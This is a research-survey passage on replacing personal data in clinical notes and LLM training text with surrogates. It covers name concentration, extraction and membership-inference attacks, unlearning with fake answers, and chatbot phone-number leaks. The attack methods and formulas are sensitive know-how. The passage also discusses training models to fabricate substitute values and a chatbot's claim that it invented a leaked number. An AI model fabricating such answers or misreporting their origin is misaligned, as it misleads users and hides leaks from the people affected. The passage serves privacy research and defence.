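Default names are harder to correct for because they follow neither the frequency of names in the population nor their frequency in the training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 short stories from small models by four developers. The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of them, and its rate per word was about 900 times that in contemporary novels. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data. Only 3.8% of the stories in the later stage of its training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, contained any of the 11 words that the four models overused most.

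### Banning the familiar names

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which names to avoid. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested this with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. It measures concentration as the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. If name *i* appears *cᵢ* times among *N* characters, that chance is

Σ *cᵢ*(*cᵢ* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

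Without special instructions, the average was 7.3%. A general request to avoid clichéd names did not lower it. Forbidding each model's 20 most frequent names cut it to about 1.6%, but most of the remainder came from new names that the models used repeatedly. One model began to use Hemlock, and another Fitzwilliam. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters, named 78 of them Zorvath.

Many of the new names were invented. In the English stories, the share of characters with a first name found in American birth records fell from 52.2% to 20.2%, and the drop was steeper in the German stories.

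Keeping count of the names already used worked better than a fixed ban. In the most successful method, the model writes the story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names. The software picks a set in which no name belongs to more than 2% of the characters so far or more than 2% of those in the model's ordinary stories. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, while 43.7% of English characters still had a name from the birth records. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets and choosing among them. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

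### What concentrated names reveal

None of these studies attacked a set of clinical notes, so the consequences for hiding in plain sight are an inference. Suppose a release contains *S* surrogate names and *L* leaked ones. Let *q*(*v*) be the share of the surrogates that are the name *v*, and *p*(*v*) the share of the leaks. An attacker who sees *v* can then calculate

odds that *v* is a leak = (*L* / *S*) × (*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)).

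If surrogates follow the same distribution as real names, *p* and *q* are equal and the attacker learns nothing from the name. Any difference between *p* and *q* helps the attacker. The table shows the formula's results for the earlier example of 960 surrogates and 40 leaks, assuming all are names.

| Name in the text | Share of leaks | Share of surrogates | Chance that it is a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
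| Any name, if the distributions match | Equal | Equal | 4% |
| A default name | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 120,000 |
| An invented name, such as Zorvath | 0 | Above 0 | 0% |
| A rare surname the model never writes, such as Quennell | Above 0 | 0 | 100% |

Default names and invented names help the attacker by making surrogates easy to discard. If the attacker can discard half of the 960 surrogates, the chance that a remaining name is real doubles to 8%. Discarding 90% raises it to 29%.

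The attacker can learn the default names by giving the same model a few hundred notes to de-identify, or by counting names in the release. If dozens of unrelated patients are called Elena Vasquez, that name is almost certainly a surrogate. An attacker can similarly cross off the names on Faker's public lists, but many real patients have names on those lists, so some leaked names would be crossed off too and stay hidden. Crossing off only ten default names would hide almost no leaked names.

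The size of this effect is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from requests for fictional characters. A model that replaces a particular name can draw on the original, which may lead to more varied choices. Sadani and Kumar's model used only ten names even though it had the originals, but it was very small and was copying its examples. A stronger model that reads whole notes might do much better.

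#### The same namesakes every time

Concentration also changes who is exposed to collisions. In the formula for expected matches, a name adds to the total in proportion to both its share of the surrogates and the number of people who have it. Suppose ten people in a region of 500,000 are called Elena Vasquez, and a hospital there releases notes on 10,000 patients. The name would appear about 0.2 times on average if surrogates followed the local population, but 600 times if a model gave it to 6% of the patients. All 600 appearances would match the same ten people.

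Someone who saw only one of the 600 notes, copied into an email or a slide, would not realize that the name is a placeholder, although a reader who saw all 600 would.

Something similar has already happened in academic publishing. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records with fabricated journal details on Zenodo, a public research archive. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. They point out that real people have that name. A search for a real researcher named Elena Vasquez may now return papers she did not write.

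Invented names avoid this problem, since nobody is called Zorvath, but they are just as easy to discard as a reserved phone number.

### Sampling from an external list

Asking a model to choose names in realistic proportions is unlikely to work by itself. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw random numbers from 15 standard distributions, such as the bell curve. When each of 1,000 numbers came from a separate request, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one answer, where they could take their earlier choices into account. A hospital that processes notes one at a time would be making separate requests.

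With 1,000 draws, such a test can detect small errors that might not matter for surrogates. But the errors were large in a more practical task, in which the models had to describe people in American census proportions. GPT-4o made 33.5% of the people Asian, against a target of 6.5%, and none Hispanic, against a target of 20%.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models produce reasonably good random numbers when they can run code or work through a random-number algorithm step by step, although this is slow and expensive. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a prompt that has the model do the arithmetic without outside tools. Letting ordinary software draw the surrogate name is simpler.

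*Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It describes a way to generate German discharge letters about invented patients. Software first draws each patient's details, mostly from lists. It then gives the language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the types of identifier to include and the grammatical form each needs, but not the values. The model writes the letter with placeholders, and the software fills them in.

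For comparison, they produced 100 letters for which language models also made up the details.

| | Details drawn by software | Details made up by models |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of surnames (entropy) | 6.52 bits | 3.14 bits |
| Equivalent number of equally common surnames | About 92 | About 9 |
| Distinct ages | 61 | 14 |

All 100 letters in the second group were about heart patients. The comparison exaggerates the problem for surrogates, because the models had no real patient to start from, but it shows that narrow choices persist in a recent model and in clinical text.

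A common compromise is to take only some names from a list. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) combines common British first names and surnames at random for patients, but uses GPT-4o to generate the next of kin. If a hospital chose surrogates this way, patients' names could be varied while their relatives' names still clustered around those the model generates most often.

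An external list also needs the right proportions. Suppose 1% of the leaked surnames are Smith, but the software draws evenly from 1,000 surnames, so only 0.1% of the surrogates are Smith. By the odds formula, a Smith in the text then has a 29% chance of being a leak, instead of 4% if the proportions matched. Bao and colleagues also recommend drawing surrogates from realistic distributions, because detectors find Faker's very typical values more easily than real ones. Realistic proportions produce more collisions than invented names would, but spread those collisions over many people.

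A hospital could combine the two approaches. The language model would read the note and identify the kind of surrogate needed, such as a man's name, a Vietnamese surname or a nickname for Joseph. The software would then draw a suitable name from a private list weighted by local frequency. None of these studies tested that combination on real clinical notes.

The software should also insert the names. Even with placeholders, Lehmann and Werthebach found 88 additional identifiers in 75 of 1,150 letters, more than half of them ages the model had made up. When they gave the model the actual values and let it write the whole text, the share of letters with an unmarked identifier rose from 9% to 21% in a sample of 100, and names became the most common type. An invented age in a de-identified note would not expose the patient, but it could contradict the record and leave a researcher unable to tell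 which age was right.

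## Replacing personal data in the text a model is trained on

A hospital that has replaced the personal data in its notes with surrogates can train a language model on them and share the model instead of the notes. Training on surrogates has little effect on accuracy for most clinical tasks, as the Swedish models showed. But a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training text, including any real names that the tagger missed.

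### Memorisation

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, or token, in its training data. Researchers say that a model has memorised a string if it has learned the string well enough to reproduce it. A common test is to give the model the words that came before the string in the training data and check whether it continues with the string.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports this test on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. The test used 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet). The largest of the six models tested reproduced 13.6% of these verbatim, and the smallest 2.7%. The largest model's rate was highest for email addresses, at nearly 20%, and below 5% for phone numbers.

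Repetition makes memorisation more likely. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) measured strings that appeared between 2 and 900 times in the training text. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share that researchers could extract by roughly the same amount. Models did reproduce strings with only a few copies, but rarely. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), some estimates put the memorised share of training sequences between 0.1% and 10%.

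The size of the training set also affects memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into the training text of their own models, using between 1 and 256 copies of each. With 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, an attacker who knew most of a biography could infer a missing detail almost every time. Memorisation was weaker when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, smaller models had forgotten them by the end.

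These findings are a concern for hospitals, which usually take a general model and train it further on their own notes, a step called fine-tuning. The most recent training text then consists entirely of those notes, which may be repeated many times.

However, repetition does not fully explain how often a name can be extracted. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on German discharge summaries. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. But the model was learning to write follow-up plans, not to predict the names. They also counted any name from the summaries as a hit, even if it belonged to a different patient. The model produced 9,638 hits before fine-tuning and 11,754 after, so many of the hits were probably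 common names it would have guessed anyway.

### Four treatments of personal data

A developer can leave personal data in the training text, delete it, replace it with a fixed placeholder, or replace it with varied surrogates.

| Treatment | Training text | What the model can later output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Harold Quennell has chest pain | The real name |
| Delete it | has chest pain | Broken sentences, or a real name that the tagger missed |
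| Fixed placeholder | [NAME] has chest pain | The label, or a missed name that is obviously not a label |
| Varied surrogates | Martin Albrecht has chest pain | A surrogate, or a missed name that looks like one |

*PrivacyMind* (2023) warns that deleting personal data can remove the subject or object of a sentence, and that a model trained on such text may write incoherently. Replacing the data with a placeholder keeps the sentence intact.

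Removing one person's data from the training text can also expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the result. They extracted some addresses with 25,000 prompts, deleted those addresses from the training text, and fine-tuned the original GPT-2-XL again. The same prompts now produced other addresses, which the first fine-tuned model could already predict fairly well. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion.

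Adding addresses can have a similar effect. In another of their tests, the addresses in a smaller set became up to about 7.5 times easier to extract when the model was fine-tuned on a larger set that included them. This could be a drawback of surrogates, which, unlike a fixed placeholder, keep the training text full of strings that look like addresses.

### What public training collections do

Large web collections mostly replace the types of personal data that a simple search pattern can find. *Dolma* (2024), a collection of three trillion tokens, covers email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If a page contains up to five of them, the software replaces each with a fixed marker for its type. It drops pages with six or more, on the reasoning that they probably contain other personal data. In the web-crawl portion, replacement affected 0.02% of documents and removal affected 0.001%.

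*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), whose main collection has 15 trillion tokens, anonymized email addresses and public IP addresses before release. An earlier Korean project, *KLUE* (2021), replaced 16 types of personal data in its training text, all detectable by patterns.

Patterns cannot reliably find names, and Subramani and colleagues say that software that uses a model to detect personal data is too slow for collections of this size. Names therefore mostly stay in the text. Patterns also flag strings that are not personal data. Subramani and colleagues estimate that only about 22% of the strings their improved detector flagged as ordinary US phone numbers in Pythia's training data were phone numbers. One false alarm was 2147483647, which begins with a Dallas area code but is a constant in many computer programs, so replacing it would corrupt their code.

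Replacing names is practical in the smaller collections used later in training. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing such data, detects names with Presidio and replaces them with values from Faker. It gives a name the same surrogate throughout one training example but starts a new table of surrogates for the next. Its developers chose surrogates because labels degraded the questions and answers that other software generates from the text.

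### Rebuilding names from word embeddings

*Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* (Abdalla et al., 2020) showed how removing identifiers can fail even if a hospital never releases a sentence. A word embedding is a list of numbers that gives a word's position in space, with words from similar contexts close together. Sharing embeddings sounds safe because the hospital releases only a vocabulary and these numbers.

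They used 400,000 consultation notes from Canadian doctors and removed 99% of the patients' names, to imitate a very good tagger. This left 1,054 separate first names and surnames, belonging to 650 full names. The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker picks out the names in the vocabulary.
2. The attacker measures the distance between every two names and treats the closest pairs as full names.
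3. The attacker measures the distance from each full name to each diagnosis, and uses it to guess what the patient had.

The second step works because a patient's first name and surname usually appear side by side. In the most vulnerable embedding, 411 of the 600 closest pairs were real full names. Picking 600 pairs at random would have found about one.

The third step was much weaker. Patients' names were farther from their own diagnoses than from other people's, the opposite of what Abdalla and colleagues expected. An attacker can still use that difference by guessing the diagnoses farthest from a patient's name. In tests with 30 randomly chosen diagnoses, the best accuracy was 8% with one guess and 15% with five. The researchers estimate that an attacker could link the full names of between 0.02% and 0.15% of all patients in such a collection to a diagnosis.

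The researchers gave their attacker a correct list of the names left in the text. A real attacker would have to find those names, but when the other names have been removed, almost any patient's name still in the vocabulary is real. This is why Abdalla and colleagues recommend replacement. If surrogates had replaced the removed names, the attacker would reconstruct far more invented patients than real ones and could not easily tell which were real.

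The researchers did not test replacement, but their experiment supports part of the argument by accident. The institute that held the notes had replaced the real names with surrogates before the researchers received the notes, so all 411 "real" names were invented. The attack evidently works on surrogates too, which is what the defense requires. The defense probably also requires consistent replacement. If software drew a new first name and surname at every mention, few surrogate pairs would repeat, and a missed name that recurred would be one of the most strongly associated pairs.

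### Randomized masked fine-tuning

Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, used surrogates to reduce the repetition of email addresses. Their method leaves the first occurrence of each address unchanged and replaces every later one with a surrogate. The software makes each surrogate by keeping one part of the original address (the first name, the surname or the domain) and picking the other two at random. For example, kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org in one place and something else in the next.

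They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on 10,000 of the Enron emails, which contained 24,480 different addresses. The most common one appeared 879 times. For comparison, they trained another model on emails stripped of the headers that contained repeated addresses. They then gave each model 16,000 prompts of ordinary web text and counted the original addresses in its output. The table shows numbers of addresses, calculated from each model's extraction rate averaged over 30 points during training. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

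| Training text | Addresses extracted | Perplexity on unseen Enron emails | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | About 75 | 6.43 | 605 |
| Later occurrences replaced | About 12 | 6.80 | 585 |
| Repeated headers removed | About 21 | 7.96 | 532 |

Joshi and Smith report that their method cut extraction by 80.8% and raised perplexity on Enron emails by 5.7%. The cut calculated from the averages in the table is 84%, probably because the reported figure averages the reductions at each point in training. Results for a second model, GPT-Neo, were similar. Removing headers worsened predictions on Enron emails more than their method did, perhaps because the model had seen fewer headers like those in the test. On Wikipedia text, removing headers gave the best predictions of the three.

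The method is not de-identification, because every real address stays in the training text once. Joshi and Smith's look-alikes may also make some real addresses easier to extract, because each shares a part with the original. Borkar and colleagues found that a model can fail to reproduce an address at first and then become able to after training on similar ones. When they removed later text that overlapped with the names in 177 such addresses, all but 10 stopped being extractable. Extraction still fell sharply with Joshi and Smith's method, which suggests that removing exact copies matters more than the added overlap.

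A look-alike address could also belong to a real person. One example in the paper, suzanne.watterberg@google.com, uses a real company's domain, and the method does not check whether an address is in use. Joshi and Smith counted only original addresses in the models' output, so their results do not show how often the models produced look-alikes. Fixed markers like Dolma's avoid this problem because they cannot belong to anyone.

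### Whether a model can hide a missed name

Hiding in plain sight should still offer some protection when a model is trained on surrogates. Any patient name the model outputs may well be invented, which gives the patient some deniability. But a model tends to output the names it has memorised best, whereas someone reading the released text sees every name. If a real name that de-identification missed appears often, it could therefore turn up in the output far more than its share of the training text would suggest.

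Suppose the text contains *L* leaked identifiers and *S* surrogates, and an attacker has a chance *m*ₗ of extracting any given leak and *m*ₛ of extracting any given surrogate. The expected share of real identifiers among those extracted is then roughly

*L m*ₗ / (*L m*ₗ + *S m*ₛ).

For the earlier example of 960 surrogates and 40 leaks, the result depends heavily on how much better the model remembers the leaks:

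| How much easier a leak is to extract | Share of extracted identifiers that are real |
|---|---|
| Equally easy | 4% |
| 10 times easier | 29% |
| 100 times easier | 81% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for clinical notes, but it is a concern because a tagger that keeps missing the name Strong could leave it in dozens of places. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports that the usual test, which takes only the model's most likely answer, underestimates extraction most for highly repeated strings. Sampling many answers would therefore help an attacker most with repeated names like Strong.

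The replacement strategy also affects the ratio. In the earlier example, the tagger missed Sandy's name once in each of 20 notes. If the software used a different surrogate at every mention, most surrogates would appear only once or twice, so a model would be more likely to memorise Sandy. If it used one surrogate in all the notes, that name would appear far more often than Sandy, and the model would be more likely to repeat the surrogate. Varying the surrogates may therefore give the least protection once a model has trained on the notes.

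Some deniability exists even without surrogates, because models can produce real strings by guessing. Ho, Lemley and Liang (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on ten-token passages from Wikipedia. The model reproduced passages that were not in its training data about 24% as often as passages that were. They argue that showing memorisation requires showing that the model gives a training string a higher probability than similar strings that were not in its training data.

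An attacker who can read a model's probabilities could make the same comparison with a list of local surnames. Quennell might score higher than other rare surnames even if the model never generated it. Surrogates would help here, because they were also in the training text and would score above the baseline too.

### Membership inference on clinical models

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular patient's notes were in the training data, which could reveal that the patient attended a certain clinic. Researchers call this membership inference. In the tests on Wei and colleagues' largest model, attacks on biographies that appeared once scored at most 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most attacks on biographies that appeared 64 times scored 1.

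*Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails for Pseudonymizing Data* (Vakili and Dalianis, 2023) tests whether surrogates reduce this risk. It uses ClinicalBERT, a model that other researchers had trained on MIMIC notes with surrogate names. The membership inference attack compares how well ClinicalBERT and a model that never saw the notes fill in hidden words in a sentence. If ClinicalBERT does unusually well, the sentence was probably in its training data.

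They ran the attack on 236,114 training items that contained names. They then swapped every name for a different one and ran it again, treating the new names as the patients' real ones. This simulates an attacker who has the original notes and targets a model trained only on surrogates.

| Names in the attacker's copy | Attack score (0.5 is chance) | Members detected |
|---|---|---|
| The names the model trained on | 0.882 | 56.6% |
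| Different names | 0.865 | 54.8% |

The attack worked almost as well with the wrong names. Vakili and Dalianis conclude that it is a poor way to measure the benefit of surrogates, because a model trained without real names cannot leak them, and the attack does not measure that protection. But the result also shows that replacement does not stop someone who already has a patient's note from detecting that the model was trained on it, whatever name the training copy contained.

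Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, found the same limit with a placeholder. They fine-tuned three models on hospital discharge summaries, once with the identifiers in place and once with each replaced by "X". Their attack looked for words that only one patient's notes contained. Almost every patient had at least three such words, and half had more than 20. The table shows the share of training-set patients the attack detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of patients whose notes were not in the training data.

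| Model | Identifiers left in | Replaced by "X" | Rare words excluded from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.9% | 15.3% | 1.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 13.3% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| RoBERTa Large | 31.1% | 26.6% | 2.3% |

The placeholder helped with two models and made things worse with the third. In the last column, the model was never trained to predict an identifier or a word unique to one patient, although those words remained in its context. This nearly eliminated the attack's success and left scores on two classification tasks unchanged.

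The attacker in this test has the full training data, as a hospital would when checking its own model before release. An outsider would find the attack harder. The collection was also small enough for the models to overfit it. Surrogates would probably protect against this attack no better than "X", because both leave a patient's unusual words in the text.

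## Training a model to answer with a substitute

Replacing personal data before training protects only the data that the tagger finds, and a model can memorise the rest. A developer could then try to hide what was missed by training the model to output an invented value, or substitute, in place of real personal data. Suppose a model has memorised that the phone number of Harold Quennell's daughter, Rose, is 555-0142. After this training, the model would answer a request for her number with 555-0178, and the person asking would not know whether that number was real.

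Training a model to answer with a substitute extends hiding in plain sight from a finished document to a system that answers new questions. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget particular material without retraining it from scratch.

### Unlearning with invented answers

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) used something close to surrogate replacement to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. Its dictionary pairs about 1,500 terms from the books with generic ones, such as "Jon" for "Harry". The method swaps the terms in a passage, records which words the model then predicts, and trains the model to make the same predictions for the original passage. The trained model should complete "Harry Potter studies" with something a generic person might study instead of magic.

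The replacement answers can give away the original. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes an unlearned model that, when asked about "he who shall not be named", said the nickname belonged to Voldemar Grunther, from the video game series The Elder Scrolls. The answer is false, but anyone who knows the Harry Potter books will recognize Voldemort in the name.

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model on several invented answers to each question. The model's forgetting score was 0.74 with five answers and 0.25 with ten. The paper warns that a model may reveal the original when it writes its own alternatives, and suggests generating them with a model that was not trained on the material.

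*CiPO* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning models, whose written reasoning could also contain the fact to be forgotten. In each round, it has the current model answer a question, then trains the model to prefer a prepared counterfactual answer, with matching reasoning, over the one it just gave. Because each round uses new answers, the training keeps targeting whatever the model still reveals.

### Fake phone numbers for people in the Enron emails

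Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, come closest to testing the proposal on personal data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Enron emails, then tried to extract the phone numbers of 468 people by giving the model their names. Their defense has three steps:

1. Find the token in each phone number that most helps the model predict the rest.
2. Train the model to make that token less likely.
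3. Train the model to give a fake number for the same person.

For the first step, they look for the sharpest relative drop in the model's prediction error from one token to the next. If *Hₖ* is the error at token *k*, they choose the token with the highest value of

*Dₖ* = (*Hₖ* − *Hₖ*₊₁) / *Hₖ*.

In one of their examples, this is the first digit after the area code.

They compared the full method with simpler ones, including training on fake numbers alone. The leak score below adds up the average rate of exact matches for each person, so it could reach 468. Another language model rated the emails each model wrote.

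| Training | Leak score | Perplexity | Email quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.7 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| The word "dummy" in place of each number | 53.3 | 16.5 | 5.7 |
| Fake numbers only | 20.2 | 14.6 | 5.2 |
| Whole numbers unlearned | 0 | 320 billion | 1.1 |
| Key tokens unlearned | 0 | 297.8 | Not reported |
| Key tokens unlearned, then fake numbers | 0 | 16.0 | 5.2 |

Fake numbers alone cut leaks by about 70%. In the full method, unlearning the key token was enough to stop the leaks, and the fake numbers mainly repaired the damage unlearning did to the model.

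The full method's leak score rose from zero to 9.8 when the attacker already knew each phone number up to and including the key token, so the numbers were not gone. With fake numbers alone, the score under the same attack was 69.1.

Addresses were harder to protect. On a separate score, with credit for partial matches, fake addresses alone reduced the risk from 60.8 to 9.9, and the full method reduced it to 7.3. But the full method lowered email quality from 5.0 to 3.6, whereas it was 5.1 with fake addresses alone, so the simpler method may be the better choice for addresses.

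In one variant, the fake phone number differed from the real one only at the key digit. The attacks still recovered no real numbers, and the emails were slightly better. But if the model did output one of these fake numbers, an attacker who knew the method could find the real ten-digit number by trying at most 90 one-digit changes.

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the fake phone numbers belonged to anyone. If 40% of the numbers in the relevant area codes were in service, about 187 of the 468 fake ones would reach a stranger. None of these unlearning studies measures leaks, collisions and usefulness together.

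### Five conditions that made surrogates work

The evidence for surrogates in clinical notes comes from settings that differ from a public chatbot in several ways.

| Condition | Clinical notes | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A separate tagger has measured recall | Researchers can test it against marked notes | Fails, because the model has no complete list of what it memorised |
| Surrogates are independent of the real data | Software can draw them from an outside list | Fails if the model invents them, but software could supply them |
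| There is one fixed release | Every reader sees the same text | Fails, because anyone can ask again |
| Readers know that the identifiers are invented | Researchers learn this when they get the data | Fails unless the answer includes a label |
| A custodian controls access | A hospital can approve each researcher | Mostly fails, because almost anyone can open an account |

The first condition is hard to restore. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues started with a list of people and their phone numbers. A developer could compile such a list by searching the training text for identifiers with a regular format, but names would be harder to list, and anyone missing from the list would get no protection.

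Retraining a chatbot also creates new releases, and removing one person's data may expose someone else's. Borkar and colleagues found that this can happen even when a developer removes training data at random. An attacker who kept answers from an earlier release could compare them with the new ones.

A provider can limit how often each user queries a model and can close the accounts of users who try to extract personal data. It loses this control once it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model privately as often as they like.

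### Asking the same question a hundred times

Repeated questioning is the most direct threat to varied substitutes. The following case is an inference, not an experiment. Suppose an attacker asks a model for Rose's phone number 100 times, and the model gives the memorised number 30 times and 70 different substitutes once each. Any single answer has a 30% chance of being right, but the attacker can identify the memorised number because it is the only one that repeats.

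The real number doesn't have to appear nearly that often. If the model gives it with probability *p* and the substitutes never repeat, the chance of seeing it at least twice in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

If *p* is 3%, 100 questions reveal the number about 80% of the time. If *p* is 1%, 500 questions reveal it about 96% of the time.

If the model defaulted to certain substitutes, as it does to certain names, those would repeat too. The attacker could learn them by asking for the phone numbers of invented people, then ignore those numbers when asking about real people.

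Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, show how much repeated questions can bring out of models that appear to have forgotten something. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and scored each answer 1 if it implied the right one and 0 otherwise. Their measure is the expected best score among *k* answers:

leak@*k* = E[max(*S*₁, …, *Sₖ*)].

| Model | One answer | Best of 128 answers |
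|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with NPO, a common method | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with their own method, RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The model in the second row had never seen the facts, yet it still got 62% of the questions right at least once in 128 attempts, so much of the apparent leakage in the other rows is guessing. An attacker would also have to know which of the 128 answers was right. Counting how often each answer appears could reveal that, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test it.

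During training, RULE repeatedly samples the model's answers and adds any that leak a fact to the material the model must forget. The resulting model scored far below the one that never saw the facts, which means that it avoids giving the right answer even by chance. That is safe for a phone number, but for a fact with few possible values, such as a blood group, the one answer that never appears would be a clue.

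Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens also kept leakage on TOFU from rising much with more attempts. But a model sampled this way gives nearly the same answer every time, so the restriction helps only if that answer is not the real one.

#### One substitute for each person

A developer could give each person one permanent substitute. If Rose's were always 555-0178, the real number would no longer be the only one that recurs when an attacker repeats the question. This works best if the model no longer gives the real number at all. If it still gave the real number 30 times in 100, the attacker would have two candidates and could call both.

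A permanent substitute also makes any collision with a real number permanent. Suppose 1,000 people ask for Rose's number and call the number they get, and 40% of the possible numbers are in service. If the model gives a new substitute each time, about 400 strangers would receive one call each, whereas if it always gives the same one, there is a 40% chance that a single stranger would receive all 1,000 calls. The wrong number could also spread to web pages, where later models might learn it as Rose's real number.

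### Phone numbers that chatbots gave out

In June 2025, a record shop worker in the United Kingdom asked the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp for a contact number for the train company TransPennine Express. *Meta AI says man’s number is a company helpline* reports that the assistant gave him a property executive's private number. When the worker challenged it, the assistant replied that it had generated the digits. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* classifies the case as a violation of privacy rights.

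In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that Google's Gemini had given out the phone number of a software developer in Israel. The number had appeared online once, in a 2015 post. The developer began receiving customer service calls, according to Novak (2026) in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), Guo's article also covered ongoing research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

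Meta AI also gave out a journalist's phone number when users asked for Meta's. Futurism reports that the journalist had published his number in roughly 300 stories that mentioned Facebook. He suspects the model learned it from those stories, and a Meta spokesperson said this was possible, but nobody has established where the model got it.

#### Invention or memory

A model can produce a working phone number from memory, from a web search or by chance, and the number looks the same in each case. In the WhatsApp case, the number belonged to someone, but this is weak evidence that the model had memorized it, because an invented number can easily belong to someone too.

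The evidence is stronger when a chatbot gives the right number for a named person, because it would almost never do so by chance. Novak asked ChatGPT for his own phone number and got one he had used for years. The number apparently came from a PDF of a records request he made to a US agency in 2016. ChatGPT seemed to have searched for the number, and training a model to forget a number does not stop it from reading that number on a web page.

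Determining whether a model invented an address or memorized it requires access to its training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-J, whose training data is public. The researchers prompted the model 5,000 times with an empty email header. On average over three runs, the output contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in the training data. They had to check each address against that data because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists.

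If a model's training data is secret, only the developer can run that check. A person whose number the model produced could not show that the model had memorised it. A chatbot's explanation would not help, because the assistant in WhatsApp could say it had generated the digits whether or not they were in its training data.

Training a model to give substitutes would make this worse, because a developer could answer any complaint by saying that the model had probably invented the number and it happened to be real. Uncertainty about which names are real protects patients from readers of clinical notes, but here it could protect the developer from the person whose number it had leaked.

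### The honesty objection

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) objects to substitutes even when they hide the truth. It defines a model as dishonest if it fabricates a replacement for something it has forgotten, and argues that this misleads users more than admitting uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, a model that had unlearned the facts about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, made up a description when asked about the drug.

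A wrong phone number is usually less dangerous than a wrong description of a drug, but the training would reward the same behavior. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models already make things up because training and tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Training on substitutes would add a deliberate reward for plausible falsehoods.

Nobody has shown whether training a model to invent phone numbers makes it invent other facts more often. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues ran their protected models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model trained only on fake numbers scored 3.2, the "dummy" version 3.4 and the full method 4.1. They give no score for the unprotected model, so the test does not show whether training on fake numbers made the model less truthful.

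The proposal may also require far more false answers than there are secrets to hide. If the model gave false phone numbers only for people whose real numbers it had memorised and said "I don't know" about everyone else, any number it gave would reveal that the person was in the training data. To avoid this, the model would have to invent numbers for people it knew nothing about.

One reply is that labeled fiction deceives nobody. Film viewers do not expect a character's phone number to work, and a user who asks for a sample letter may be happy with an invented address, which is not a lie if the answer labels it as invented.

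That is a good defense of invented values in drafts and examples. It works less well for someone who wanted to call Rose, because a number labeled as false is no more useful to them than a refusal. People can also copy the number without the label, as they did in the wallet-card case even though the card was marked "specimen".

Labeling substitutes also conflicts with hiding leaked numbers among them, because hiding works only if readers can't tell which numbers are real. If the model labels only its substitutes, any unlabeled number must be real. It could label every number as invented, but then the labels on leaked numbers would be false.

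### Refusals, placeholders and other alternatives

A developer who wants to protect memorised data has several options besides an unlabeled substitute. The last option in the table, an outside layer, is software that replaces personal details before they reach the chatbot and puts them back in its reply.

| Response | Could it mislead a user or reach a stranger? | Could a leaked value hide among such responses? |
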